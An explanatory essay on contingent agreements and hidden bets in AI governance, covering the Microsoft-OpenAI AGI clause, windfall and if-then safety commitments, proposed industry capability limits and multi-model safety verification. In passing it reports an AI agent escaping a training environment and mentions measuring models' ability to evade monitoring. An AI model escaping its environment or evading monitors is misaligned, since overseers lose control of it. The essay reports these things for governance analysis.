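Negotiators often miss contingent agreements unless they have been taught to look for them. In experiments by Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner, business students read two cases illustrating contingent contracts. Those who had to compare the cases were much more likely to write such a contract in a later negotiation than those who studied the cases one at a time. *It's a Bet!* (2005) argues that negotiators find these agreements when they thoroughly explore ways to build on their differences, and are less likely to do so when their concern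 for the relationship and their accountability to others are out of balance. Neither result shows whether the agreements were good, since a pure bet would also count as a success.

### Verifying the event and limiting the stakes

Both sides must be able to tell whether the event has happened. One homeowner, commenting on the Program on Negotiation's article, describes a contract to finish a room a month before a baby was due, with a $250 penalty for each day of delay. Exact plans and an independent inspection settled what counted as finished.

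The parties must also have no good way to cause or prevent the event to affect the payment. The artist's royalty would have given the company a reason to undermarket her designs. *Bargaining over bets* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2009) analyses this problem for two people who have different priors and can bet only on something that at least one of them can influence. If neither could influence it, they would want the largest possible bet, because their combined expected gain would rise in proportion to the stakes.

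Eliaz and Spiegler give the example of a joint project that succeeds only if conditions are good and both members work. Suppose that in good conditions the first member gains 3 more by working than by shirking. If a bet leaves that member more than 3 better off when the project fails than when it succeeds, the member will always shirk, so the project will never succeed and there will be nothing to bet on. The stakes can therefore be no larger than what a member would lose by manipulating the result. Eliaz and Spiegler also consider people who keep their beliefs private. For bets that leave behaviour unchanged, they show that the best feasible bet is easier to arrange when the amount lost by manipulating the result is similar for both people and in both states.

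A contingent agreement also needs a way to make the losing party honour it. Lawrence Susskind, another of the experts in the Program on Negotiation's article, says that contingent contracts make commitments self-enforcing because the parties don't have to renegotiate after a surprise. But a party that understands the terms may still refuse to honour them. The homeowner can withhold part of the fee or sue, but states have no comparable court, and neither do AI developers whose promises to one another are voluntary.

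### A developer and a regulator

A developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new system has a serious hazard, and a regulator thinks the chance is 60%. If they cannot agree, the system stays off the market and each gets 0. They consider an agreement to test the system and deploy it only if the test is clear. A clear result is worth 9 to the developer and 3 to the regulator. If the test finds a hazard, each loses the 1 it spent on testing. The developer expects

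0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 1 = 8.5

and the regulator expects

0.40 × 3 − 0.60 × 1 = 0.6

so both sign. At a shared hazard probability *p*, the developer gains if *p* is below 0.9 and the regulator gains if it is below 0.75, so any shared belief below 0.75 supports the agreement. It also passes the stricter test of whether each side gains by the other's belief. At 60%, the developer would still expect 3, and at 5% the regulator would expect 2.8.

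Now they consider adding a side payment of 5, which goes to the developer if the result is clear and to the regulator if it is not. The developer expects to gain another 4.5 and the regulator another 1. But the side payment benefits the developer on average only if the true probability of a hazard is below 50%, and the regulator only if it is above 50%.

| | Clear result (developer / regulator) | Hazard found (developer / regulator) | Each expects (developer / regulator) | Shared hazard probabilities that support it |
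|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, then deploy only if clear | 9 / 3 | −1 / −1 | 8.5 / 0.6 | Below 75% |
| Side payment alone | 5 / −5 | −5 / 5 | 4.5 / 1 | None |
| Both together | 14 / −2 | −6 / 4 | 13 / 1.6 | Between 33% and 70% |

The package in the last row passes the no-betting test if we compare it with no agreement at all, because the gains from testing hide the bet. To find the bet, we have to compare the package with the same agreement minus the side payment. Principals should therefore check a long agreement clause by clause.

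The testing clause would be worth having even if the parties agreed about the risk, because it adapts what they do to what they learn, whereas the side payment is worth having only because they disagree. Whether a clause changes anyone's actions doesn't settle whether it is a bet. The robot that gave Alice the red cakes and Bob the green ones acted on what it saw, but the colour mattered only because they had bet on it. Some clauses that only move money aren't bets either, such as insurance, which moves money to people when they need it most.

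The side payment also damages the test. Without it, both parties hope for a clear result, which is worth 10 more than a hazard to the developer and 4 more to the regulator. With it, a clear result is worth 20 more than a hazard to the developer but 6 less to the regulator. Any side payment above 2 would make the regulator hope for a hazard. Suppose the developer would lose 15 in penalties and later harm by passing off a hazardous system as safe. The developer would not do this under the original agreement, but any side payment above 2.5 would make it worthwhile.

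Suppose now that the test, so far assumed to be perfect, misses some hazards, and that each party loses 30 if a hazardous system is deployed. The regulator will then sign only if it thinks the test misses fewer than about 3.4% of hazards. The developer would expect a payoff of 7.05 even if the test missed all of them, because it thinks the system is probably not hazardous. The developer therefore has little reason to pay for a better test, and the regulator should have the main say in choosing one. The two may also disagree about how good the test is, and they would then have to settle that disagreement before the clause could help them avoid their original factual dispute.

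### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The best-known contingent term in the AI industry concerned *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the partnership that Microsoft and OpenAI began in 2019, Microsoft's licence and other commercial rights covered only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

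The clause was partly adaptive. OpenAI wanted a non-profit board to control any AGI, and someone could support that aim whatever the chance of reaching AGI soon. But the clause would also transfer very valuable rights from Microsoft to OpenAI. Microsoft would expect to lose little by agreeing if it thought AGI was remote, while OpenAI would expect to gain a lot if it thought AGI was close, so in commercial terms the clause worked like the side payment.

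It was a very poor trigger because the definition left room for argument and the party that would gain from a declaration was also the one entitled to make it. Eliaz and Spiegler's reasoning implies that a bet one side can win at little cost can support only very small stakes, but these stakes grew with OpenAI's revenue. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test that defined AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profits are easier to check than intelligence, but a company could pass that test without AGI or build AGI without passing it.

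The revised agreement of October 2025 improved the trigger by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. It also made less depend on the trigger. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

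In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 whatever technical progress it makes, up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. They have replaced most of the bet with dates and sums of money, which are much easier to check, but the agreement now adapts less if AGI arrives.

### Windfall commitments

A windfall commitment is a promise by an AI developer to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the best-known version, the *Windfall Clause*, in 2020. They had in mind profits above about 1% of the world's economic output, which no company has come near, and suggested that the share a company owes should rise in steps with its profits.

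A company's promise to share a windfall from AI only moves money, but both sides can expect to gain from it even if they agree on how likely the windfall is. Suppose the company gains 1 in goodwill by signing, and the public loses 0.5 because the government regulates the company a little less strictly in return. If the windfall comes, the company loses only 20 by paying, since its owners will be enormously rich anyway, and the public gains 100. The company expects to gain if the chance of a windfall is below 5%, and the public expects to gain if it is above 0.5%. If they agree on any chance between those figures, both favor the deal. It works like insurance for the public against one company taking most of the gains from AI.

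The best time to ask for this promise is while the windfall looks unlikely, because a company that thought it had a 20% chance of one would not sign these terms. But a promise made on that basis is hard to keep, because its cost becomes clear only when the company is richer and more powerful than ever, and better able to move profits between subsidiaries or renegotiate.

OpenAI's own structure shows the difficulty. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to its non-profit parent. In 2025, with many investors to satisfy, it dropped the cap. Altman said the cap had made sense when it looked as if a single AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. In exchange for the old arrangement, the non-profit received about 26% of the new company, plus a right to more shares if the share price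 rises more than tenfold after 15 years. That right is still a windfall commitment, and anyone can check whether it has been triggered once the shares have a public price.

### If-then commitments in safety frameworks

AI developers' safety frameworks contain contingent terms meant to prevent harm rather than divide money. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises that if its models reach a specified dangerous capability, it will not go further until it has put specified safeguards in place. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. The Forum's report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers check for such capabilities. To estimate the risk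 of a biological attack, for example, testers can ask novices to simulate the main steps with and without a model, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

*RSPs are pauses done right*, a 2023 post by an Anthropic researcher, welcomed the campaign for a pause in AI development but criticized it for lacking a coherent policy. As a concrete first step, the post recommended responsible scaling policies, Anthropic's name for this kind of framework. These policies suit people who disagree about facts, because someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are decades away expects the commitment to be almost no burden, while someone who thinks they are a year away gets a promise to stop when it matters.

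The simplest contingent agreement is the developer and regulator's testing clause, which both could support under a wide range of shared beliefs. But such an agreement can become a bet if the parties trade concessions to get it. Suppose a government offers a developer lighter reporting rules in return for a promise to stop for a year if its models cross a threshold. The lighter rules are worth 1 to the developer and −2 to the government. Stopping would be worth −10 to the developer and 5 to the government. The developer thinks there is a 5% chance of crossing the threshold, so it expects to gain 0.5. The government thinks the chance is 60%, so it expects to gain 1. Both sign, but no single probability would give both an expected gain, because the developer needs it to be below 10% and the government needs it to be above 40%.

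The developer in this example promised to stop largely because it doesn't expect to have to. If its models cross the threshold, it will be 9 worse off than if it had never signed, and will try to get out of the agreement. The agreement would be sounder if stopping were worth 40 to the government, because any shared belief between 5% and 10% would then support it. The government could also afford to compensate the developer if it had to stop.

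AI developers have weakened their commitments as the capabilities those commitments describe came closer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to hold back more capable models, whatever its competitors did, until its safeguards were adequate. A good argument for such changes is that one developer's pause may achieve little if the others carry on. But a commitment that lapses when a rival misbehaves has a second trigger, and the developer that wants to be released usually decides whether that trigger has occurred.

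Developers have also slowed down without tying the delay to a capability threshold. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. A fixed wait is easy to verify because nobody has to judge what the model can do. But without that judgment, the wait can't be matched to the model's risk, so two weeks may be far too long for a harmless model and far too short for a dangerous one.

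Triggers closer to the real danger are harder for outsiders to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators had extensive access to the company but could not publish most of the evidence they found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. If a commitment depended on how much AI was speeding up research, rivals would have to trust an assessment without seeing its main evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. More people could then examine the evidence,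 but it would remain as ambiguous as before.

### Evolving limits on capability

The most ambitious proposal would apply one if-then commitment to the whole industry. In a September 2026 essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers could not keep scaling at full speed for much longer with alignment and monitoring in their current state. Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that he wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. In November he proposed common limits and a way to measure them (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

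A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin's (2026) report for The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious developers are not left behind. They add that caution has already put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, because in September it paused training and testing of its strongest models when an agent escaped a training environment.

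The proposal leaves out most of what a contingent agreement needs. Constantin notes that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh on the principle, since a rule that made developers prove their safeguards first could restrict them tightly. But it is fair about the current text, because developers cannot break a limit until the proposal specifies where it is.

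An adaptive rule makes the length of a pause depend on developers' safeguards. Optimists can accept it because they expect developers to meet each safety requirement quickly, and pessimists can accept it because they expect a long wait. But the rule could still contain a bet on which developer has to stop first. Suppose a developer that stops loses 6 and its rival gains 4, and each of two developers is 80% sure the other will reach the limit first. Each expects to gain 2, although together they will lose 2. If they shared the same belief about who would stop first, at least one would expect to lose. If the pause is also worth 3 to each because it gives everyone time to improve monitoring, each would expect to gain 2 even if both were equally likely to stop first, so the rule no longer depends on their overconfidence.

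Who has to stop first depends on the measure used. OpenAI favours *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers usually use a closely related measure called pretraining loss, and lower is better for both. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal on the company's behalf and published Anthropic's loss figures. He reads the proposal as a plan for each developer to commit individually to common limits, and not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. But he argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

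Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not register what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. The Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's own overall measure:

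| Comparison | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. Kaplan thinks developers could very easily change their training methods to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. By Eliaz and Spiegler's argument, a number so easy to manipulate cannot support a high-stakes agreement. A limit on pretraining alone would also push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a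 Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's further concern that developers held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

These objections count against using loss as the only trigger, but Kaplan doesn't reject loss altogether. According to 凤凰网科技, he would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer than loss to what people fear, but METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that outsiders would find at least the last one hard to verify.

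An alternative is to limit developers' inputs instead of their outputs. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the computing power companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to avoid it, and that lets reasonable experts agree on most cases. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest such definition would cover everything an AI company does, but this would leave no computing power free for safety research.

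The size of individual training runs is a poor substitute for this kind of total. 凤凰网科技 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. A treaty that set its threshold at that level would not have covered those models.

Even with a perfect measure of capability, developers would need to agree on when safeguards were good enough to go further. OpenAI's *Our principles* anticipates periods when the company will have to work with governments and other developers to ensure they have "sufficiently solved" serious problems before continuing. An optimist and a pessimist can both agree to that wording because each can interpret "sufficiently" differently. A regulator who thinks a hazard is 60% likely will want a test that rarely misses it, while a developer who thinks it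 is 5% likely will accept almost any test. If they don't set the standard until a model reaches the limit, they will have to settle it when delay is most expensive.

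## One world model or one per stakeholder in safety verification

A contingent agreement may require a developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before continuing development. One way to show this is to verify the system against a safety specification, but the result depends on the world model used. Parties who disagree about facts therefore have to decide whose model the verifier should use.

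Dalrymple and colleagues leave open whether stakeholders should share one world model or each have their own. Their definition allows one world model, a set of them or a distribution over them, and likewise for specifications. In their formal version, a specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model. This could be the probability that nobody gets hurt if the system follows the policy and the world works as the model describes. The verifier computes or estimates the number, and the system passes if the result is in a permitted range. The definition does not tie any model or specification to a particular stakeholder, so several designs fit it.

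### Four designs

Suppose that each party brings its own world model and its own requirement, such as a limit on the probability of some kind of failure. The parties could choose between these designs:

- *Agreed-model checking*: the parties settle on one model, and the verifier checks every requirement in it.
- *Mixture checking*: the parties give each model a weight, and the verifier checks every requirement in the weighted mixture.
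- *Own-model checking*: the verifier checks each party's requirement only in that party's model.
- *All-model checking*: the verifier checks every requirement in every party's model.

Under agreed-model checking, a certificate means the policy is safe enough if the model is right. A party that doubts the model cannot learn from the certificate how large the risk is by its own estimate.

Even parties who accept the same model can disagree about how far to trust it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that provably meets its specification over *n* steps in a model whose probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε. The policy should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 100 steps, a party who sets ε at 0.002% would calculate a failure risk of up to about 0.2%, while a party who sets it at 0.03% would calculate up to about 3%, fifteen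 times as much.

Mixture checking gives each party only a loose guarantee. If a party's model has weight *v* and the risk under the mixture is at most 1%, the risk under that party's own model is at most 1%/*v*. This bound is 2% for a party with half the weight and 5% for a party with a fifth.

The parties also have to mix whole models, as if a coin tossed at the start decided which one is true. Suppose a system will run 100 times, and it never fails in one model but fails in 5% of runs in the other. With equal weights, the risk of at least one failure is about 50%. Averaging the two failure rates to get 2.5% per run would give a risk of about 92%, because it assumes that each run has the same 2.5% chance of failure even after 50 successes.

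Stakeholders do not need to agree about facts if each checks the policy against its own world model. Each gets the same result it would have reached by checking privately, but does not learn whether that result is compatible with anyone else's.

All-model checking gives each party the most assurance, because the party's requirement must hold under its own model and everyone else's. The requirement then also holds in every mixture of the models, because the probability of failure in a mixture is a weighted average of the probabilities in the separate models. The parties therefore don't have to bargain over weights. Gayer and colleagues' unanimity rule similarly requires that everyone gain according to everyone's beliefs. For a given policy, all-model checking needs no more computation than mixture checking, since both require the verifier to calculate each requirement's probability in each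 model.

### A 1% limit with estimates of 0.2% and 3%

Two parties agree that a system may have at most a 1% risk of failing in its first year. The risk is 0.2% in A's model and 3% in B's. An equal mixture gives

0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 3% = 1.6%

and the policy fails. If A's model has 80% of the weight, the result is

0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 3% = 0.76%

and the policy passes, although B's estimate is three times the limit. The policy passes whenever B's model has less than about 29% of the weight. Geometric pooling would let it pass even with equal weights, at about 0.78%.

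A certificate that reported only the 0.76% would hide the dispute. It would not show B that the verifier had found a 3% risk under B's own model, or show the public that one of the two parties considered the system unsafe. Mixture certificates should therefore list each model's result and weight, so that anyone who prefers other weights can recalculate the average.

Own-model and all-model checking both reject the policy because it fails B's requirement in B's model. The two designs differ only when a policy meets each party's requirement in that party's own model.

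### Two 99% guarantees that cannot both hold

Two regions, A and B, share an AI system that prepares their power grids for a storm. The storm will come from either the north or the south. To save money, the system protects region A only against a storm from the north and region B only against a storm from the south. Each region requires a 99% chance of keeping its power.

Let E be the event that the storm comes from the north. Region A keeps its power if E occurs, and region B keeps its power if E does not occur. The probability of E is 99.5% in A's model and 0.5% in B's.

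| | In A's model | In B's model | In an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A keeps its power | 99.5% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Region B keeps its power | 0.5% | 99.5% | 50% |

Own-model checking certifies this policy because each region's requirement passes in that region's own model. Each proof is valid for the model it uses, but one of the regions is certain to lose power. In any single model, the two regions' probabilities of keeping power add up to 1, so they cannot both be 99%. This is spurious unanimity, since both regions accept the policy only because they disagree about the storm.

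The error comes from reading the two certificates together. In a single model, two guarantees of 99% leave at most a 2% chance that either requirement fails. Engineers add failure probabilities this way when they build a safety case from separate parts, but the sum does not work for guarantees from different models. Here the chance that at least one requirement fails is 100% in both models. If the regions had added a joint requirement that both keep their power, the policy would have failed it in either model. Someone who depends on both grids and had no part in the agreement would want that requirement most.

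All-model checking rejects the policy because region A's chance of keeping its power is only 0.5% in B's model. It would accept a more expensive policy that gave each region a 99.2% chance of keeping its power, whichever direction the storm came from.

But all-model checking can also reject policies that involve no bet. Suppose a policy meets A's requirement with 99.5% probability in A's model and 98% in B's, and meets B's requirement with 99.5% probability in both. Each party is satisfied by its own model's predictions, and both requirements pass in A's model, so the parties' agreement does not depend on their disagreement about the facts. The policy still fails because B's model gives too low a probability of meeting A's requirement, even though A has seen and rejected that prediction.

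A less strict design would keep own-model checking but also require that there be a single model in which every requirement passes. This condition adapts the no-betting test of Gilboa and colleagues. The design would accept the policy that was blocked because of B's forecast and reject the one for the storm. To guard against far-fetched models, the parties could require the single model to be a mixture of their own models. The verifier could then apply the test using only the numbers it already has for each requirement in each model.

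| Design | Risks of 0.2% and 3%, limit of 1% | Policy for the storm | What a certificate establishes for each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed model | Depends on the model | Fails | Its requirement holds if the agreed model is right |
| Mixture | Fails at 50/50, passes at 80/20 | Fails at any weights | Its requirement holds on average, but perhaps not in its own model |
| Own model | Fails for B | Passes | Its requirement holds in its own model |
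| Own model, plus one shared model | Fails for B | Fails | The same, and all the requirements could hold together |
| All models | Fails | Fails | Its requirement holds in everyone's model and every mixture |

All-model checking is appropriate when a policy puts outsiders at risk, because outsiders have no reason to prefer either party's forecast. If only the parties bear the risk, the shared-model condition is enough to rule out bets, and each party can still use its own predictions to judge whether its own requirement is met.

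### Checking a policy against many models

Verifiers often represent the world as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Like the partially observable process in Critch and Russell's theorem, an MDP gives the probability of each next state after each action, but in an MDP the system can always see the current state.

If the policy is fixed and uses only the current state, the verifier can calculate its risk of failure under each model by solving one equation per state. If ten parties each supply one model and one requirement, checking every requirement under every model produces 100 results. The number of states is usually a bigger problem. A world described by 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion possible states, and each additional fact doubles the number. According to *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026), methods that construct provably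 correct policies are impractical in open-ended settings because they need an explicit, finite model and have to explore it exhaustively.

An *interval MDP* replaces each transition probability with a range, such as 0.2% to 3%, so it can cover infinitely many models at once. The verifier works backwards from the end. In each state, it gives every possible next state its minimum probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst next states first, up to their maximums. The result is the highest risk that the ranges allow. A *robust MDP* generalises this to other sets of probabilities.

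These calculations take time that grows polynomially with the number of states, provided that the worst case in one state does not restrict the worst case in another. This assumption makes the check more cautious than all-model checking. Suppose a system completes two stages. In A's model, the risk of failure is 0.1% in the first stage and 0.7% in the second, and B's model reverses these figures. The total risk is about 0.8% in each model, so the policy passes a limit of 1%. An interval MDP allows each stage to have any risk from 0.1% to 0.7%. It therefore includes a model that neither party believes, in which both stages have a 0.7% risk. The total risk in that model is about 1.4%, so the policy exceeds the limit.

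*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* permits this kind of model, since its formal definition lets a world model return a set of probability distributions for each state and action. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using such sets for human behaviour. The model would list the ways each person might behave, and the policy would have to pass verification for every combination of behaviours. Parties could then agree on what people might do without agreeing on how likely each behaviour is.

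If the sets can link different states in arbitrary ways, finding the worst case becomes *NP-hard*, so the computing time is likely to grow exponentially on the hardest instances. An intermediate approach is to keep a short list of complete models. Jean-François Raskin and Ocan Sankur introduced *multi-environment MDPs* for this purpose in 2014. The models share states and actions but have different transition probabilities. The aim is to find one policy that performs well enough in all of them without knowing in advance which is true.

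Such a policy can learn as it goes. Suppose a system can run a chemical process at high or low pressure. In A's model, failure has a probability of 0.2% at low pressure and 3% at high pressure, and in B's model these figures are reversed. Either setting breaks the 1% limit in one of the models, and choosing by a coin toss gives 1.6% in both. But suppose the system can first run a harmless test that has a 90% chance, in both models, of pointing to the safer setting. Following the test gives a risk of

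0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.48%

in both models, so the policy passes and the parties don't have to settle their dispute first. They do have to agree on how reliable the test is. An interval MDP would miss this solution because it would allow a 3% risk at either pressure whatever the test had found.

Finding a policy that learns can take a great deal of computation. In 2023, Marck van der Vegt, Nils Jansen and Sebastian Junges proved that deciding whether any policy is certain to reach its goal eventually in every environment is *PSPACE-complete*, which researchers think is harder than NP-complete. They also proved that such a policy may need an exponentially large memory. Checking a proposed policy against a few models is much more realistic than searching for the best policy.

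Delgrange discusses a related method, *safe policy improvement*. It keeps a set of world models consistent with the data so far, and accepts a new policy only if the policy provably does at least as well as the existing one in all of them. Because the data determine the set, a stakeholder's model is removed once the evidence contradicts it. But existing versions need a lot of data and do not scale to general settings. They also cannot exclude a model that fits all the data but makes different predictions about situations nobody has seen. In one of Delgrange's examples, a warehouse delivery robot discovers a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but the robot has never observed the forklifts that use the shortcut, so the verifier has to mark the route as uncertified.

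### When no policy passes

Adding more models makes it more likely that no useful policy will pass in all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an extreme version that uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. Some narrow tasks can meet this requirement, but very few useful actions are safe in every possible world.

If no policy passes, the parties can look for a lottery over policies. Suppose one policy has a risk of 0.2% in A's model and 1.6% in B's, and another has these risks the other way round. Each breaks a 1% limit in one model, but a coin toss between them has a risk of 0.9% in both. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies how to find a lottery that every party accepts, or certify that none exists, when asking the parties what they will accept is burdensome. If their preferences are already known, a linear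 program can do this. The paper does not consider whether parties might answer strategically. Also, once the coin lands, one party will see a 1.6% risk and may want to withdraw.

A shorter certificate is another option. Dalrymple and colleagues propose approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass again or switch to a safe mode. If B's 3% risk is spread evenly over a year, the risk over three months is about 0.8%, which is under the limit. But four such certificates in a row would bring the total back to 3%. A shorter certificate therefore helps only if the parties use the first three months to learn whose model is better, or if the limit applies to each period separately.

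They also suggest monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong, and handing control to a trusted backup if any appear. A backup matters because switching a system off can itself be dangerous, for example when it is controlling a moving car. With several models, the parties could agree in advance which observations would count as evidence against each one.

### The Open Agency Architecture

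David Dalrymple had already sketched a system with many models and many stakeholders. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which Dalrymple posted under the name davidad, separates learning a world model from finding out what stakeholders want, and separates both from planning and acting.

The world model is a large class of models. AI services would help write it in a form people can review, and a version-control system would record which stakeholders had approved each part, where they deferred to one another and where they agreed to disagree. Other AI services would help stakeholders express what they want in terms of the model. A second version-control system would store these preferences and update them whenever the model changed.

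An AI planner would then search for policies that did well under various weightings of the stakeholders' preferences. A verified simulator would look for ways each policy could go wrong. A *bargaining solver* would calculate how much each policy was worth to each stakeholder and select a Pareto-optimal compromise, using a verifiable source of randomness if the compromise required a lottery. Finally, the stakeholders would review the result and decide whether to deploy it, for example by a weighted majority vote.

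For safety, this comes close to all-model checking, since the policy has to meet its specification under every model in the class. The bargaining step is less clear, because a class of models gives a range of expected utilities, and the draft does not specify which value the solver should use.

The choice would determine whether the system settles bets between its stakeholders. If the solver used each person's own model, it would settle Alice and Bob's bet on the colour of the cake, which both prefer to an even cut. If it valued each policy under the worst model for that policy, from a class that included both of theirs, the bet would be worth only 3 to each, and the solver would choose the even cut. But this worst-case rule would also reject good policies whenever the class contained one sufficiently pessimistic model.

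A central uncertainty in the plan is whether any policy would pass. A commenter on the post illustrated the aim with the task of putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. The verifier would have to prove that a policy very probably does this, and has no other large-scale effects, in every model in the class. The class must be broad enough to include a model that would expose a dangerous policy, but not so broad that even a harmless policy fails in some model. The commenter thought that much of the plan rested on finding such a class, and that if one existed, a very small example should be able to demonstrate the idea. According to the commenter, Dalrymple agreed and planned to produce such an example.

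Dalrymple argued that if any of the plan's main hypotheses were false, this would become clear before deployment, so the attempt would flop rather than cause a catastrophe. That is plausible if the plan fails because no policy passes. It is less plausible if the stakeholders respond by removing the models that keep policies from passing, since one of those might be the accurate one.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

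In March 2024, Dalrymple added a note to the post explaining that the thesis for *Safeguarded AI* had largely replaced it. This £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally aimed to build *gatekeepers*, AI systems that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI systems.

In an October 2024 call for proposals, ARIA offered £3.4 million for up to 18 months of work on the programme's social side. It asked how groups could deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risks, and which bargaining methods could best handle irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' "goals, risk tolerances, and preferences", a list that does not include differences in belief.

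The omission matters because a dispute about facts can look like a difference in risk tolerance. Suppose A and B would both accept a failure risk of up to 1%. The verifier uses A's model, which gives a system a 0.2% risk of failing, but B thinks the true risk is 3% and so believes the model understates risk by a factor of 15. To keep its own estimate of the risk below 1%, B will ask for a limit of about 0.07% in A's model. A procedure that collects only risk limits will record B as extremely cautious, although B tolerates the same risk as A.

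Aggregating the limits could then discard B's belief. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes that stakeholders use multi-winner voting, which can represent affected groups fairly, to choose the measures an AI system must satisfy, and median-based procedures to set the thresholds. Medians are sensible for values because they limit the influence of outliers and strategic votes. But if three parties ask for 1%, 1% and 0.07%, the median is 1%, and B's warning about the model has no effect, even if B has the best evidence. The paper calls choosing measures and thresholds together an open problem. A procedure for parties like A and B would also have to collect their views on the model.

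ARIA lists six funded projects. Markus Brill leads one on using social choice theory to aggregate safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya's project is about deliberation over AI specifications. Cullen O'Keefe works on AI systems that follow the law. Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe and Yang Zhang study how to verify an AI system's safety while preserving privacy, which would help parties unwilling to reveal their systems to one another. The other two projects cover formal models of society and the governance of organisations that develop advanced AI.

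Brill's project supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which applies social choice theory to collective consent. As the project's title suggests, it studies what people want from a system and what they will accept. This would help A and another party with different values agree on a limit, but agreeing on a limit would not resolve a dispute about whether the risk is 0.2% or 3%.

The programme has changed direction since the call. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that AI companies' models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, so it no longer seemed worthwhile to fund a separate team to develop AI for the programme's tools. ARIA instead broadened the tools to cover areas such as software, hardware and systems with many AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure. ARIA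 has since made Nora Ammann programme director, with Dalrymple as technical advisor.

Ammann reports in the May 2026 thesis that the programme moved £18 million from the cancelled AI work towards these tools. She also thinks timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* page advertises rolling funding for cybersecurity work.

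The change makes factual disagreement easier to manage, because a program's behaviour is much less open to dispute than an economy's. Parties with different views about AI can check the same proof that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. Some assumptions about the world remain, though. For security software, the world model includes a *threat model*, which describes what attackers can do, and experts can disagree about that too.

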